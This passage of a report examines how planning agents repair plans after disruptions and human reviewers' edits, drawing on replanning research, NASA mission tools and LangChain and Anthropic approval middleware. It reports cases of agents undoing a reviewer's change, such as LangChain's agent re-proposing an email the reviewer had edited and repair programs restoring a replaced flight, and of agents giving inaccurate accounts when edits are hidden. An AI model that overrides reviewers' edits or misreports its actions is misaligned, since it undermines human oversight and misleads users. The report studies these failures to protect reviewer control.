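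Moving the taxi from 10:30 to 13:30 adds 2 to the distance, because it removes one action and adds another. Booking a different taxi firm for 10:30 also adds 2, though only the time change affects the lunch.

A small distance isn't always what people need. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, distinguish three kinds of replanning:

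| Kind | What the new plan should preserve | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Nothing | To find a plan quickly |
| Similarity | The old actions | To make the changes easier to check, explain and communicate |
| Commitments | Conditions that other agents rely on | To avoid upsetting plans that depend on this one |

They put all three into the same planner by turning whatever should survive into soft goals, which the planner may miss but is penalized for missing. They tested all three on 48 simulated warehouse problems in which packages fell off vehicles and vehicles broke down. The commitments included a forklift holding a certain package and a package reaching the person who would pack it.

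Restarting was orders of magnitude faster than the other two methods. Planning for similarity preserved the most actions but generally broke the most commitments. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest that the few actions it changed may have been the ones that created the commitments, and that some of the actions it kept no longer served their purpose.

The same can happen on a business trip. If the agent has already emailed the schedule, moving the lunch changes only one booking but breaks a promise to the client. Switching to an earlier flight and taxi changes two bookings, so the plan is less similar to the original, but it causes less trouble because the promise is kept.

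### A test on 700 disrupted itineraries

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2026) compares repair and replanning on travel plans. Each case begins with an itinerary that a traveller has accepted. A flight, hotel or attraction then becomes unavailable, and the task is to revise the itinerary so that it still meets the traveller's original requirements.

Of the 500 cases with a single disruption, 375 had a valid revision. In the other 125, the traveller required the missing hotel, so the correct response was to report that no plan was possible. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all of them had a valid revision.

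The researchers tested three methods:

- **Full replanning.** A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a solver called Z3 builds a new itinerary. The solver makes no attempt to stay close to the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair.** IPyHOPPER reconstructs a task tree from the old itinerary and repairs the affected branches.
- **Local editing.** A language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the old itinerary. This method is an adaptation of an earlier system called iTIMO.

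The two methods that use a language model were each run with Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. To measure stability, Yuan and colleagues divided each itinerary into slots, such as the flight on a certain route or the hotel in a certain city. They counted the changes, which they call logical edits, and the share of the original slots that stayed the same. The ranges below cover the three language models:

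| Disruptions | Method | Success | Average changes | Slots preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Full replanning | 84.6–97.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| One | Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% |
| One | Local editing | 67.0–88.6% | 1.0 | 92–93% |
| Two or three | Full replanning | 84.0–93.0% | 9.0–9.1 | 57% |
| Two or three | Hierarchical repair | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Two or three | Local editing | 67.0–75.5% | 2.1–2.2 | 86–87% |

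With one disruption, the best replanner solved 485 cases and IPyHOPPER solved 484, but the replanner changed the plan more than six times as much. With several disruptions, the best replanner solved 186 cases and IPyHOPPER solved 178.

Differences in which cases each method repaired don't explain the gap. In the 346 single-disruption cases that both IPyHOPPER and the replanner with Gemini repaired, the replanner made 6.8 changes on average and IPyHOPPER made 1.0. This check is needed because the figures for changes and preserved slots cover only successful revisions, so a method could look stable by failing on the hard cases.

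A better explanation is that the solver received no penalty for changing the old plan, even for switching a hotel that was still available. The study therefore shows what happens when a replanner ignores the old plan, but it doesn't show how well a replanner would do if instructed to preserve it.

Small changes sometimes took a lot of computation. For a single disruption, local editing used about 19,000 to 24,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per case, while full replanning used about 900 to 1,400. IPyHOPPER needed no language model and usually finished in about two seconds, but it reached its 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 cases with several disruptions.

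Recognition of the impossible cases varied more between language models than between methods. Five of the seven combinations of method and model recognised at least 98% of these cases, but replanning with DeepSeek recognised 68% and local editing with Qwen recognised 48%. An agent that doesn't recognise an impossible case may keep searching for a plan that doesn't exist or propose one that breaks a requirement.

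Yuan and colleagues caution that the methods also differed in their computing budgets and in the options they could consider, so the results can't be attributed to repair or replanning alone. The disruptions were also artificial.

### When to repair, replan or give up

Tewari's model turns the choice into a calculation. Let d be the depth of the damage, meaning the footprint as a share of the plan. The value of each option is

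repair: U_R(d) = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ · δ_R(d) · n

replan: U_P = V − c_P − σ · δ_P · n

abandon: U_A = W

V is the value of the best plan now available, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is than that one. c_R(d) and c_P are the penalties for the computation used to repair the plan and to make a new one. δ_R(d) · n and δ_P · n are the distances of the repaired plan and the new plan from the old one. σ is the penalty for each unit of distance, and it represents the trouble that a changed plan causes for everyone who relied on the old one. W is the value of giving up, which can include handing the problem to a person.

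The model makes these main assumptions:

- As the damage gets deeper, repair costs more, gives a worse plan and changes more steps.
- With no damage, repair costs nothing and changes nothing.
- Repair never changes more of the plan than replanning does.
- When the whole plan is damaged, repair is no better than replanning, apart from any difference in how much they change.

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the advantage of repair:

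φ(d) = [c_P − c_R(d)] − Δ(d) + σn[δ_P − δ_R(d)]

φ(0) is positive because replanning has a cost and repair has none. As d rises, φ(d) can only fall, so it crosses zero at most once. If it crosses, the agent should repair when the damage d is below the crossing point and replan when it is above. If it never crosses, repair is always at least as good as replanning.

The penalty σ on changes can shift the threshold substantially. Tewari's example has a plan of 30 steps worth 40 units, with c_P = 3, δ_P = 0.8, c_R(d) = 6d^1.2, Δ(d) = 8d^1.5 and δ_R(d) = 0.25d. With no penalty, φ(d) reaches zero at d ≈ 0.32, so the agent replans once damage affects about a third of the plan. A penalty of 0.25 per unit raises the threshold to about 0.65. Above roughly 0.67 per unit, replanning is never the better choice.

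When a new plan is worth less than W, the agent never replans. It repairs the plan if the damage is shallow and gives up if it is deep.

The penalty for changing a plan, σ, matters more as planning takes less computation. If computing a new plan takes no time or resources and σ is zero, the threshold falls to zero, and the agent should replan after every disturbance. A language model that can rewrite a travel plan in seconds is close to this situation. Each rewrite might be slightly better than a repair, but a reviewer would have to read the whole plan again after every small edit. An operator who wants stable plans has to penalize changes or forbid some of them.

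Tewari extends the model to plans that need repeated repairs. Each repair adds to a "patch debt", which increases the resources needed to run the plan. If the debt can grow large enough, the agent should eventually stop patching and rebuild the plan. This result assumes that repairs always add to the debt, which is false if a repair also tidies up the plan.

Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses possibly holding investments that the paper's themes could affect in value. Anyone can check the threshold result without trusting Tewari, because it follows from a few lines of algebra. Its relevance to real agents is less certain, because Tewari ran no experiments with agents and fitted none of the parameters to data. The paper's numerical checks, including 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model, test the mathematics but not the assumptions.

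### When a person made the change

Most of this research concerns plans disrupted by outside events, such as an airline cancelling a flight. No repair can put the cancelled flight back in the plan. But when a reviewer replaces a flight, the original is still on sale, and the easiest repair may be to buy it, undoing the reviewer's edit.

IPyHOPPER could do that. Suppose the goal includes lunch at 12:30 and the reviewer swaps in the 13:00 flight. A taxi from the airport would then arrive too late, and so would a train. The program moves up the tree to the task of getting to the city, tries other ways of doing it, and finds the 10:00 flight. The resulting plan is valid and within the spending limit, but the repair has failed because it restores the plan the reviewer had just changed.

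Measures of stability would reward this failure. The table shows the distance of four possible plans from the agent's proposal, and from the version in which the reviewer has swapped the flight and everything else is the same:

| New plan | Distance from the proposal | Distance from the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Original flight restored | 0 | 2 |
| Third flight, landing at 10:15 | 2 | 2 |
| Reviewer's flight and the hotel only | 5 | 3 |
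| Reviewer's flight, with taxi, lunch and email changed to fit | 8 | 6 |

The plan that most reviewers would probably want ranks last by either measure. Cancelling the lunch counts as a smaller change than moving it, because moving it removes a step and adds a changed one, while cancelling it only removes a step.

Soft goals have the same weakness. If the planner gets a penalty of 1 for each step of the edited plan it doesn't keep, keeping the reviewer's flight adds a penalty of 3, for the taxi, lunch and email, while dropping the flight adds only 1. Talamadupula and colleagues had a good reason to make their goals soft, since a change in the world may have made some of the old actions impossible. But the reviewer's flight is an instruction, and the agent shouldn't drop it to keep the other three steps.

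The edit therefore has to be a hard requirement, with stability deciding only among the plans that meet it:

choose the π′ with the smallest D(π, π′), among valid and permitted plans with a′ ∈ π′ and a ∉ π′

Existing programs could be adapted to do this. SHOPFIXER already freezes the actions that have run, and it could freeze the reviewer's step in the same way. A simpler method is to tell the repair program that every flight except the reviewer's choice is unavailable. Removing only the original flight isn't enough, because the program could then book the third one.

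The protection should cover only what the reviewer changed. If a reviewer moves the taxi to 13:30 and the original firm has no cars then, the agent can call another firm without undoing the edit, because the reviewer changed only the time.

Changes to the other steps can still carry an ordinary penalty, but Tewari's single penalty for every change is too crude. The penalty should be higher for steps that other people already rely on. For example, changing the lunch affects a client who may have turned down other invitations, while changing the unsent email affects nobody.

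A reviewer's edits also have to stay protected through later repairs. A reviewer might choose the flight in the morning and a quieter hotel in the afternoon. If the agent then rebuilds the plan because it has had too many patches, the new plan still has to include both choices. An agent that stores only the latest version of the plan can't tell which steps the reviewer chose, so the edits have to be stored separately.

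Tests of repair programs would also need to measure how often the repaired plan keeps the human's edit. Yuan and colleagues check that a revised itinerary is valid and avoids the unavailable items, which is enough when an airline cancels a flight. When a person has edited the plan, a valid plan that drops the edit should count as a failure.

If no repair can keep the edit, for example because lunch is fixed at 12:30, the agent should report the conflict. If it runs out of time before finding a repair, it should say that instead. IPyHOPPER ran out of time in 12 of Yuan and colleagues' cases, all of which had a solution. If an agent reports a timeout as proof that no plan exists, the reviewer may give up the cheaper flight unnecessarily.

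## How planning tools respond when a person's change causes a conflict

When a reviewer's change conflicts with the rest of a plan, software can move other steps until the plan works again, keep the change and mark what it broke, or stop and ask. NASA has used the first two approaches in real missions, and its engineers recorded what operators liked and what operators had to work around. Tools for language-model agents have the same three options, but usually lack the detailed list of constraints that NASA's tools had.

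### Moving the other steps

In January 2004, NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars. Each rover needed a new plan every Martian day, and staff on Earth had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, agree on a plan and turn it into commands. Scientists requested more observations than a rover could make, so that none of its time or power would go to waste. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the program that operators used to build a plan from these requests.

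MAPGEN showed the rover's activities on a timeline. When an operator dragged one activity to a new time, the program moved others as needed to keep the plan valid. It stored start times as variables, with limits on the gaps between them, so one plan represented many possible schedules.

Barrett and Starbird (2006), in *Drudgery Relieving Commands for Mixed Initiative Planning*, show how to do this without a full planner. They write a constraint between activities A and B as (A, [low, high], B), which means

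A.start + low ≤ B.start ≤ A.start + high

The program first works out all the constraints that follow from the ones it has. When someone moves A, it then gives every linked activity B a new start time:

B.start ← max(A.start + low, min(A.start + high, B.start))

B stays where it is if the limits allow, and otherwise moves only as far as it must.

Suppose that the taxi in the business trip has to leave at least 30 minutes after the landing, and that the lunch has to begin at least an hour after the taxi leaves. It follows that the lunch can't begin until 90 minutes after the landing. If the reviewer drags the flight along a timeline, the formula gives these results:

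| Flight lands | Taxi leaves | Lunch begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 (original) | 10:30 | 12:30 |
| 10:30 | 11:00 | 12:30 |
| 13:00 | 13:30 | 14:30 |

A half-hour flight delay moves the taxi but not the lunch, because there was slack before the lunch. If the reviewer pins the lunch to 12:30, the flight can land no later than 11:00. The reviewer cannot drag it past that limit, so they could not place the 13:00 flight on the timeline.

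This calculation deals only with times, so it would not rewrite the email or check the client's calendar.

Some of MAPGEN's constraints were safety rules, which forbade combinations such as moving the rover's arm while driving. Others came from scientists, who required, for example, that atmospheric measurements be at least 30 minutes apart. The planner also added some arbitrarily. When two activities could not overlap, it had to put one first, even if either order would do.

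In an ordinary drag, the program kept the planner's arbitrary choices, so an activity pushed others ahead of it instead of moving past them. Operators sometimes wanted to change the order, so the developers added a "super-move", which relaxed those choices until the operator finished the move. An AI travel agent similarly needs to distinguish the client's constraints from its own choices. The client's availability should limit where the reviewer can put the lunch, but the agent's decision to book the hotel before the flight should not limit anything.

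To limit the disturbance, MAPGEN kept a reference schedule of activity times. After a change, it chose the valid schedule closest to this reference. It updated the reference continually, so it tried to preserve the operator's edits along with everything else. But it protected an edit only as long as it didn't violate a constraint.

### How rover operators worked with enforcement

Barrett and Starbird report that operators used the constrained drag heavily and liked it. Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues (2006) report in *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* that the two rover teams made nearly 2,000 plans with MAPGEN and related tools in just over two years.

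Operators rarely used the command to plan everything automatically, even though its plans included nearly as many observations as possible. They had to defend each plan at an approval meeting, and the automatic plans lacked a structure they could easily explain. The program also lacked many of the scientists' preferences. For example, a scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not specify that noon was best. Operators preferred to add a few observations at a time, which let them understand the plan as it grew.

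Enforcement also got in the way of simple changes. To swap two activities, an operator often had to delete one, move the other and then put the first one back. Many activities could not overlap with the rover's communication sessions, so an operator could not push a chain of activities from one side of a session to the other. Some operators deleted the session, moved the chain across and then re-inserted the session, though forgetting to re-insert it would have been a serious mistake.

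The super-move avoided this danger because the rules came back into force automatically. Herrmann includes this automatic return in the definition of an intervention, so that users can't forget to restore normal operation. An agent that lets a reviewer suspend a constraint could also restore it automatically after the edit.

Another problem was explaining conflicts. If an activity would not fit, MAPGEN could produce a minimal set of conflicting constraints, but the set could contain hundreds of them. During planning, only the developers used this feature, and they used it to find faults in the program. Bresina and colleagues worked on summarising the explanations, and two steps of compression typically cut them to about a tenth of their length. Operators also wanted to freeze parts of the plan and to work temporarily with plans that broke rules. The developers designed a way to switch constraints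 off and on but never had the chance to build it.

These observations come from people who built the tools or worked alongside the operators, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with a different response to conflicts. The workarounds are still good evidence, because operators under severe time pressure probably wouldn't have deleted a communication session if the program had offered an easier way.

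### Keeping the change and marking the conflict

NASA changed its approach for the next Mars missions. In Ensemble, the platform for the new planning tools, the user could put an activity almost anywhere. The program listed any violations and tried to explain them, but it did not fix them until the user clicked "Fix Violations". It then marked every activity it had moved, and the user could undo the changes.

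Aghevli and colleagues give two main reasons for the change. Users found it disconcerting when activities moved for no apparent reason, even if the program was correcting a violation. The program's rules could also be wrong or out of date, since staff sometimes authorised exceptions during the day's negotiations. A program that always enforced its rules would block those exceptions.

As a compromise, Barrett and Starbird propose enforcing only the constraints that the current plan already meets. If a reviewer puts the flight at 13:00 and leaves the taxi at 10:30, the program stops enforcing the gap between them. It still enforces the gap between the taxi and the lunch, so the rest of the plan keeps meeting its constraints while the reviewer works on the flight. Once the reviewer moves the taxi to a suitable time, the program can enforce the gap between the taxi and the flight again. Resuming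 enforcement never moves anything unexpectedly, because it affects only constraints that already hold.

PASSAT, a planning system designed with special operations missions in mind, gives users even more freedom. *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003) describes the system's library of templates, which set out standard ways to break a task into smaller ones. The templates are guidelines, so a user can drop a task, add one, or override a constraint. When PASSAT can't confirm a constraint, it adds it to an agenda, and the user can tell the system to disregard it. According to the paper, a user might do this because they have more recent information, know that the constraint is too strict for the situation, or want to explore what would happen without it.

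A PASSAT user can also sketch a few tasks and have the program fill in the rest. Earlier programs of this kind required the templates to allow at least one plan containing the whole sketch. *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003) drops this requirement. Its program looks for tasks whose conditions don't hold and for tasks that have no place in the templates. In the trip, a 10:30 taxi for someone who lands at 13:00 would have the first problem, and an extra taxi that serves no purpose would have the second. The program suggests repairs, and the user chooses among them.

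PASSAT's agenda is useful because it lets users sort and filter unresolved problems, and a large plan can contain many at once. But the description of PASSAT reports no user tests, so it's unclear how often users overrode constraints or whether their exceptions were justified.

### An astronaut who could not fix the plan

Playbook, a scheduling tool for astronauts, also marks violations without correcting them. Ground staff normally schedule the crew of the International Space Station to within five minutes. *Lessons Learned from International Space Station Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test*, by Marquez, Hillenius and colleagues, describes five sessions between December 2016 and July 2017 in which one astronaut took over some of this work.

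The astronaut dragged activities from a list onto a timeline on an iPad. Playbook put a red outline around any activity that broke a constraint, and it shaded the times when a selected activity would break one. In the first three sessions, the astronaut practised and scheduled parts of a day. In the last two, the astronaut planned a whole day and carried out the plan after staff on the ground approved it.

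In the fourth session, the astronaut could not produce a plan without violations. One activity seemed to cause a violation wherever the astronaut placed it. The solution was to move several activities, but the shading showed only where one activity could go if the others did not move.

The business trip has the same problem. With a 10:30 taxi, the tool would shade every landing time after 10:00, and with a 12:30 lunch, it would shade every taxi time after 11:30. A reviewer who looked only at the flight might conclude that a 13:00 landing was impossible. To avoid violations along the way, the reviewer would have to move the lunch first, then the taxi and then the flight, the reverse of the order in which most people would think about the trip.

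The problem did not arise in the fifth session, and the astronaut completed a plan with no violations. In *Facilitating Crew-Computer Collaboration During Mixed-Initiative Space Mission Planning*, Zheng, Shelat and Marquez (2023) add that the astronaut partly blamed the failure in the fourth session on not understanding the reasons for the constraints. At the time, Playbook marked violations without explaining the constraints in detail.

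The developers have since added explanations in simple language, suggested fixes that a user can accept with a click, and a command that moves a network of linked activities together. This command resembles MAPGEN's constrained drag, except that the user has to ask for it. Crews on simulated missions on Earth have used Playbook to make plans without violations.

In *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, 16 crew members on four simulated missions each scheduled a day for their whole crew. The half who had scheduling aids finished 20% faster and committed 33% fewer violations, though neither difference was statistically significant. Such aids probably matter most in complicated plans, since *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines* (Marquez, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) found that inexperienced schedulers did worse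 when there were many constraints.

Playbook also needed a rule for conflicting edits by two people. The station and the ground had separate copies of the schedule, which synced every 15 minutes when the satellite link allowed. If the astronaut and mission control had changed the same thing, the astronaut's version took precedence, but mission control could then override it. The astronaut also had to finish each plan two days in advance, because control centres around the world had to approve it. A plan without violations could therefore still be unacceptable to some of the people it affected. Marquez (2024) reports that astronauts on the station still could not rearrange their own schedules.

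### Stopping to ask

MAPGEN did not prompt its users for help while it was planning. TRAINS and its successor TRIPS, from the University of Rochester, instead let a person and a program work out a transport plan through dialogue. Allen and Ferguson (2002) describe a design with a separate problem-solving layer between the software that manages the conversation and the software that reasons about plans. They thought researchers had paid far too little attention to the gap between what automated reasoners can do and what their human partners need.

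In the trip example, a planner can establish that no valid plan contains both a 13:00 landing and a 12:30 lunch. Reporting "no solution" would be correct, but it would not give the reviewer any options to choose from. It would be better to ask, "To make the 12:30 lunch, you would have to land by 11:00. Should I ask the client about 14:30, or look for another flight?"

MAPGEN's users wanted to know, for example, which activities they would have to remove to allow more driving, or which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole panorama would not. To answer such questions, the program would have to solve several versions of the problem, which takes more computation than giving a warning.

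Asking the reviewer protects them from unwanted changes but delays the work, possibly until the next morning if they have gone home.

### Tools for language-model agents

Rover planners had explicit rules about times, power and equipment, but language-model agents often have only a list of steps written in ordinary language. Two research tools, Magentic-UI and Cocoa, let users add, edit and remove these steps. According to He and colleagues, users of Gemini Deep Research and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, typically review a plan in a chat and ask for changes.

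A plain list doesn't show which steps depend on an edited one. Suppose a programmer changes the third step of a coding agent's plan from "store the dates as text" to "store the dates as numbers", and the seventh step searches the dates for the text "March". The model has to work out from the wording alone that the seventh step must change too. It might do so correctly, but it has no list of constraints to check the result against.

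AMBIPOM, a program by He and colleagues, does record which steps use other steps' results. They call a user's direct changes to the plan "structural edits" and written comments that a language model acts on "semantic edits."

He and colleagues tested AMBIPOM with 13 people from an industrial research lab, most of whom used language models constantly. Each participant corrected eight plans that could contain errors, to try to get the right answer to a question, such as the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books. For four plans, they used a basic version with direct editing and written feedback on the whole plan. For the other four, they could also give feedback on a selected part, and merge or split steps by hand or with the model's help.

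| Average result | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps in the final plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Rounds of editing and running the plan | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Separate operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of direct editing, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The additional tools made direct editing feel easier but did not improve the results. The two versions differed by only four correct answers out of 52 tasks each, which isn't good evidence that the tools did harm. He and colleagues think the main difficulty had moved from making changes to checking that the changes fit the rest of the plan. One participant asked for a visual comparison of the plan before and after each revision, similar to the marks Ensemble put on activities it had moved.

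Ten participants inspected and corrected the plan before they ran it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. Running early is reasonable for a question about books, where a failed run does no harm, but a reviewer can't use it to find out whether a non-refundable flight fits the plan.

Involving people also doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju studied 248 people who worked with a language-model agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. They varied how much people were involved in planning and in execution. The agent could work well when its plan was good and people took part in execution where necessary, but people easily misplaced their trust when a plan only looked plausible. A reviewer who approves an edited plan that reads well may therefore still need another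 chance to step in before an important action.

### Why unchanged steps can give a wrong answer

For 250 of the 1,150 damaged plans in AMBIPOM's benchmark, all for arithmetic problems, He and colleagues compared two ways for a language model, GPT-4o, to follow the same repair instruction. The model could rewrite the whole plan, or it could write a sequence of edits, such as "add this step" and "connect these two", which the program then applied in order. They ran the repaired plans and checked the final answers:

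| Repair needed | Correct after rewriting the whole plan | Correct after an edit sequence | Edit sequences that could be applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a step's description | 86.0% | 90.7% | 43 of 50 |
| Give a step to a different agent | 86.0% | 86.0% | 50 of 50 |
| Add a step | 86.0% | 26.8% | 41 of 50 |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86.0% | 37.0% | 27 of 50 |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0% | 16.7% | 36 of 50 |
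| All repairs | 84.0% | 55.3% | 197 of 250 |

The overall figure of 55.3% overstates how often the edit sequences succeeded because it excludes the 53 that contained an invalid operation. If those count as failures, edit sequences led to a correct answer in 109 of 250 cases, or 43.6%.

Yet the edit sequences had a perfect stability score because they left every step outside the intended change untouched, while the rewritten plans occasionally altered one.

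A question from the user study can show how this happens. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The house is now worth $200,000 and has cost him $130,000, so his profit is $70,000. Suppose a plan subtracts only the purchase price, and a user asks for a new step that adds up all the costs. If the model inserts this step but leaves all the old steps unchanged, including the final subtraction that should use the new total, the plan still gives $120,000.

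The stability score counts how many of the other steps stayed the same, not whether the plan now connects them properly. That is why edit sequences did well when a repair affected one step's description or agent, and badly when it required new connections. Each operation in a sequence also has to fit the plan left by the previous ones, so an early mistake can spoil later operations. A model that rewrites the whole plan can make all the connections consistent at once.

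When the model rewrote only a selected part, letting it also change that part's inputs and outputs lowered the share of correct answers from 54.5% to 18.7%. This is probably because the revised part no longer produced what the unchanged steps around it needed. An agent that is allowed to change the taxi's time but not the lunch has a similar problem.

He and colleagues also tested 51 faulty plans that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had produced by itself, using GPT-5.4 in place of the human reviewer. Feedback on the whole plan led to a correct answer for 20 plans, and feedback on a selected part did so for only one. Many of the plans had several connected faults, and to give targeted feedback, GPT-5.4 also had to find the right part to select.

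The exact percentages are probably out of date, since GPT-4o is an old model. In the same study, GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans out of 200, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51, plus another 16 that the program could not read. A current model might write much better edit sequences. But even a perfect model can't produce a correct plan if the software prevents it from changing a step that has to change.

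An advantage of an edit sequence is that a reviewer can inspect each operation. An agent could get some of the benefit of each approach by rewriting the whole plan and then showing the reviewer every difference from the old one. He and colleagues suggest previews of this kind, along with warnings about steps that have lost their connections or have mismatched inputs.

### Which response suits which conflict

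The right response depends on who would bear the consequences of a wrong correction, and on how sure the software can be that there is a conflict at all:

| Conflict | Response | Example from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| The edit clashes only with an arbitrary choice by the agent | Drop the agent's choice | The agent had planned to book the hotel before the flight |
| A reliable rule has one obvious fix, which affects only the reviewer | Move the other step, show the change and allow the reviewer to undo it | An unbooked taxi has to leave at 13:30 |
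| The rule may not apply, or the reviewer is still editing | Keep the change and flag the conflict | A colleague may be taking the 10:30 taxi |
| The fix would affect other people, spend more money or alter the goal | Ask | The client would have to meet at 14:30 |
| No valid plan contains the edit | Explain the conflict and ask what should give way | The lunch has to begin at 12:30 |

Enforcement worked for rover operators when the constraints were reliable and they could see the other activities move as they dragged. An agent that infers constraints from ordinary language will sometimes be wrong. Wrongly flagging the 10:30 taxi wastes a few seconds of the reviewer's time, but wrongly moving it may leave a colleague waiting at the airport. Flagging is therefore the better default when the agent has guessed a constraint.

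However, flagging a conflict is safe only if there is time to resolve it. A rover plan went through an approval meeting and further checks before anyone sent commands to Mars, but an AI travel agent might start booking a second after the reviewer clicks "continue". The agent should let the reviewer keep an inconsistent draft as long as necessary, but hold back any call whose usefulness depends on how the conflict is resolved. That can include calls outside the edit's footprint. The hotel booking doesn't depend on the flight, but if the client can't meet at 14:30 and the reviewer cancels the trip, nobody will need the room.

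A single edit may call for more than one response. After the change to the 13:00 flight, the agent could put a 13:30 taxi and a revised email in the draft, mark both as changed, and ask about the lunch. If the reviewer answers that the client is free only from 12:30 to 13:30, the agent should not book the flight until the reviewer has chosen between the cheaper fare and the meeting.

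## Permission, notice and record when the edited action runs

An edit that causes no conflict can still go wrong after the changed call has run. In November 2025, lesong36 reported such a failure in LangChain's GitHub issue 33787, *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*.

In the reported test, a user asked an agent to send an email with the subject "Test" and the text "Hello". LangChain's software paused the call for review. The reviewer changed the subject to "this is a test" and the text to "don't reply". The tool, which only simulated sending, confirmed the changed email. The agent then proposed the original email again. This proposal also needed approval, so the reviewer could still stop it, but only by rejecting an email that the edit was supposed to have replaced.

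### Why the agent proposed the original email again

For each new step, the software sends the language model the conversation so far, and the model writes the next message. On lesong36's account, the failure happened like this:

1. The user's request for an email headed "Test" entered the conversation.
2. The model proposed a call that matched the request.
3. The reviewer changed the call, and the software ran the changed version.
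4. The tool's confirmation of an email headed "this is a test" entered the conversation.
5. The model compared the request with the confirmation, concluded that the user's email had not gone out, and proposed it again.

Step 5 is reasonable given the information the model had. An agent should fix its own mistake in a subject line, and nothing in the conversation showed that a person had changed the subject on purpose. The reviewer had attached a message asking the agent to drop the original call, but that message never appears in the logged conversation.

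The log shows the edited subject and text inside the agent's own message, as if the agent had written them. zhangzhefang-github (2025), who proposed a fix, first suspected that the software had not saved the edit properly and that the model still saw its original call. But saving it properly did not solve the problem, because the user's request still called for the original email. The proposal also describes a second symptom, in which a user asks for an email to one address, the reviewer redirects it to another, and the agent reports that it went to the first.

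To tell the model about the edit, the proposed fix inserted a note between the tool call and its result, but OpenAI's interface rejected the conversation because a tool's result has to follow the call directly. The automated tests had missed this because they used a simulated model. A LangChain maintainer called the problem "super tricky" and was wary of over-engineering the hidden instructions to the model.

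### What different designs tell the agent

LangChain now puts an edit notice at the start of the tool's result, which also satisfies OpenAI's ordering rule. The default notice tells the model that a human reviewer replaced its call, that the change was intentional and authorised, and that the model must not reissue the original call. It then lists the call that ran, with all its arguments.

The notice is on by default in the Python version, and developers can reword it or switch it off, according to LangChain's reference page *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*. For the JavaScript version, LangChain documents the notice only for the newer mode, which pauses separately for each call. The older mode is still the default. So whether an agent learns of an edit can depend on which programming language its developer chose.

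Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, took the opposite approach in May 2026. According to its documentation page *Handle approvals and user input*, if a user approved a call with changes, Claude saw the result but "isn't told you changed anything". The page recommended approving with changes for cleaning up inputs, adding constraints and limiting access. If the user wanted a different action, it suggested blocking the call and explaining why. Anthropic still listed both options in November 2026.

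In Tallam's architecture for governing agents, the "modify" operation returns the changed action to the agent as if it had been the original, and the agent reasons from the changed version. The architecture can also refer a decision to a person, who may answer with "modify", so it can treat a human edit the same way.

Each design leaves room for a different mistake after the change of flight:

| Design | What the agent has to go on | Possible mistake |
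|---|---|---|
| Notice (LangChain) | Its own call, the notice and the result | It ignores the notice and proposes the 10:00 flight again |
| Silence (Anthropic, May 2026) | Its own call and the result | It thinks it booked the 10:00 flight and leaves the taxi at 10:30 |
| Replacement (Tallam) | The edited call, presented as its own | It thinks it picked the 13:00 flight by mistake and changes it back |
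| Refusal with an explanation | The refusal and the reviewer's reason | It proposes a third flight |

### When silence is safe

It is reasonable not to tell the agent about a change that makes no difference to anything it will later do or report. In Tallam's example, the software replaces a sensitive identifier with a harmless stand-in that works just as well in later steps. Withholding notice can also protect private information. LangChain's default notice repeats the arguments of the call that ran, so a reviewer who types a card number into a call also reveals it to the model.

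But it's hard to know in advance that a change will never matter. The sample code on Anthropic's May 2026 page confines an agent to a safe folder by replacing "/tmp" with "/tmp/sandbox" in every command. Suppose Claude searches /tmp for a report. The edited command searches the safe folder instead and finds the file at /tmp/sandbox/report.txt. Claude sees that path in the result and asks to open it. The code makes the same replacement, producing /tmp/sandbox/sandbox/report.txt, which doesn't exist. Claude has no way of knowing why a file it just found is missing.

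In the flight example, the agent's next step depends largely on what the booking tool returns. If the tool returns only a confirmation number, the agent has no sign that the landing time has changed, and it emails the client about a 12:30 lunch. If the result includes the 13:00 landing, the agent can spot the difference but might treat it as a booking error and try to correct it.

Silence about an edit also makes the agent's reports unreliable. An agent that believes it booked the 10:00 flight will tell the user so. Under Tallam's design, the agent would name the right flight but might invent a reason for a choice it never made. This does little harm when the user is also the reviewer, but when the reviewer works for the operator, a customer using the agent may never learn that someone overrode their request.

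Notice should therefore be the default whenever an edit changes something that the user asked for or that a later step depends on. Edits without notice are better limited to technical changes that the developer has tested with the steps that follow.

### What a notice should include

LangChain's default notice treats every edit as a replacement for the original call and tells the agent not to propose that call again. This is usually right, but a reviewer might change "delete all orders from before 2025" to "count all orders from before 2025" to see how many there are, and may still want them deleted afterwards.

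zhangzhefang-github proposed even broader wording. It told the model that the task was complete, which would be false for a travel agent that had booked the flight but not yet dealt with the taxi. It also told the model to describe the edited details and not the user's original request. The report would be accurate, but the user might not notice that the agent had done something different from what they asked.

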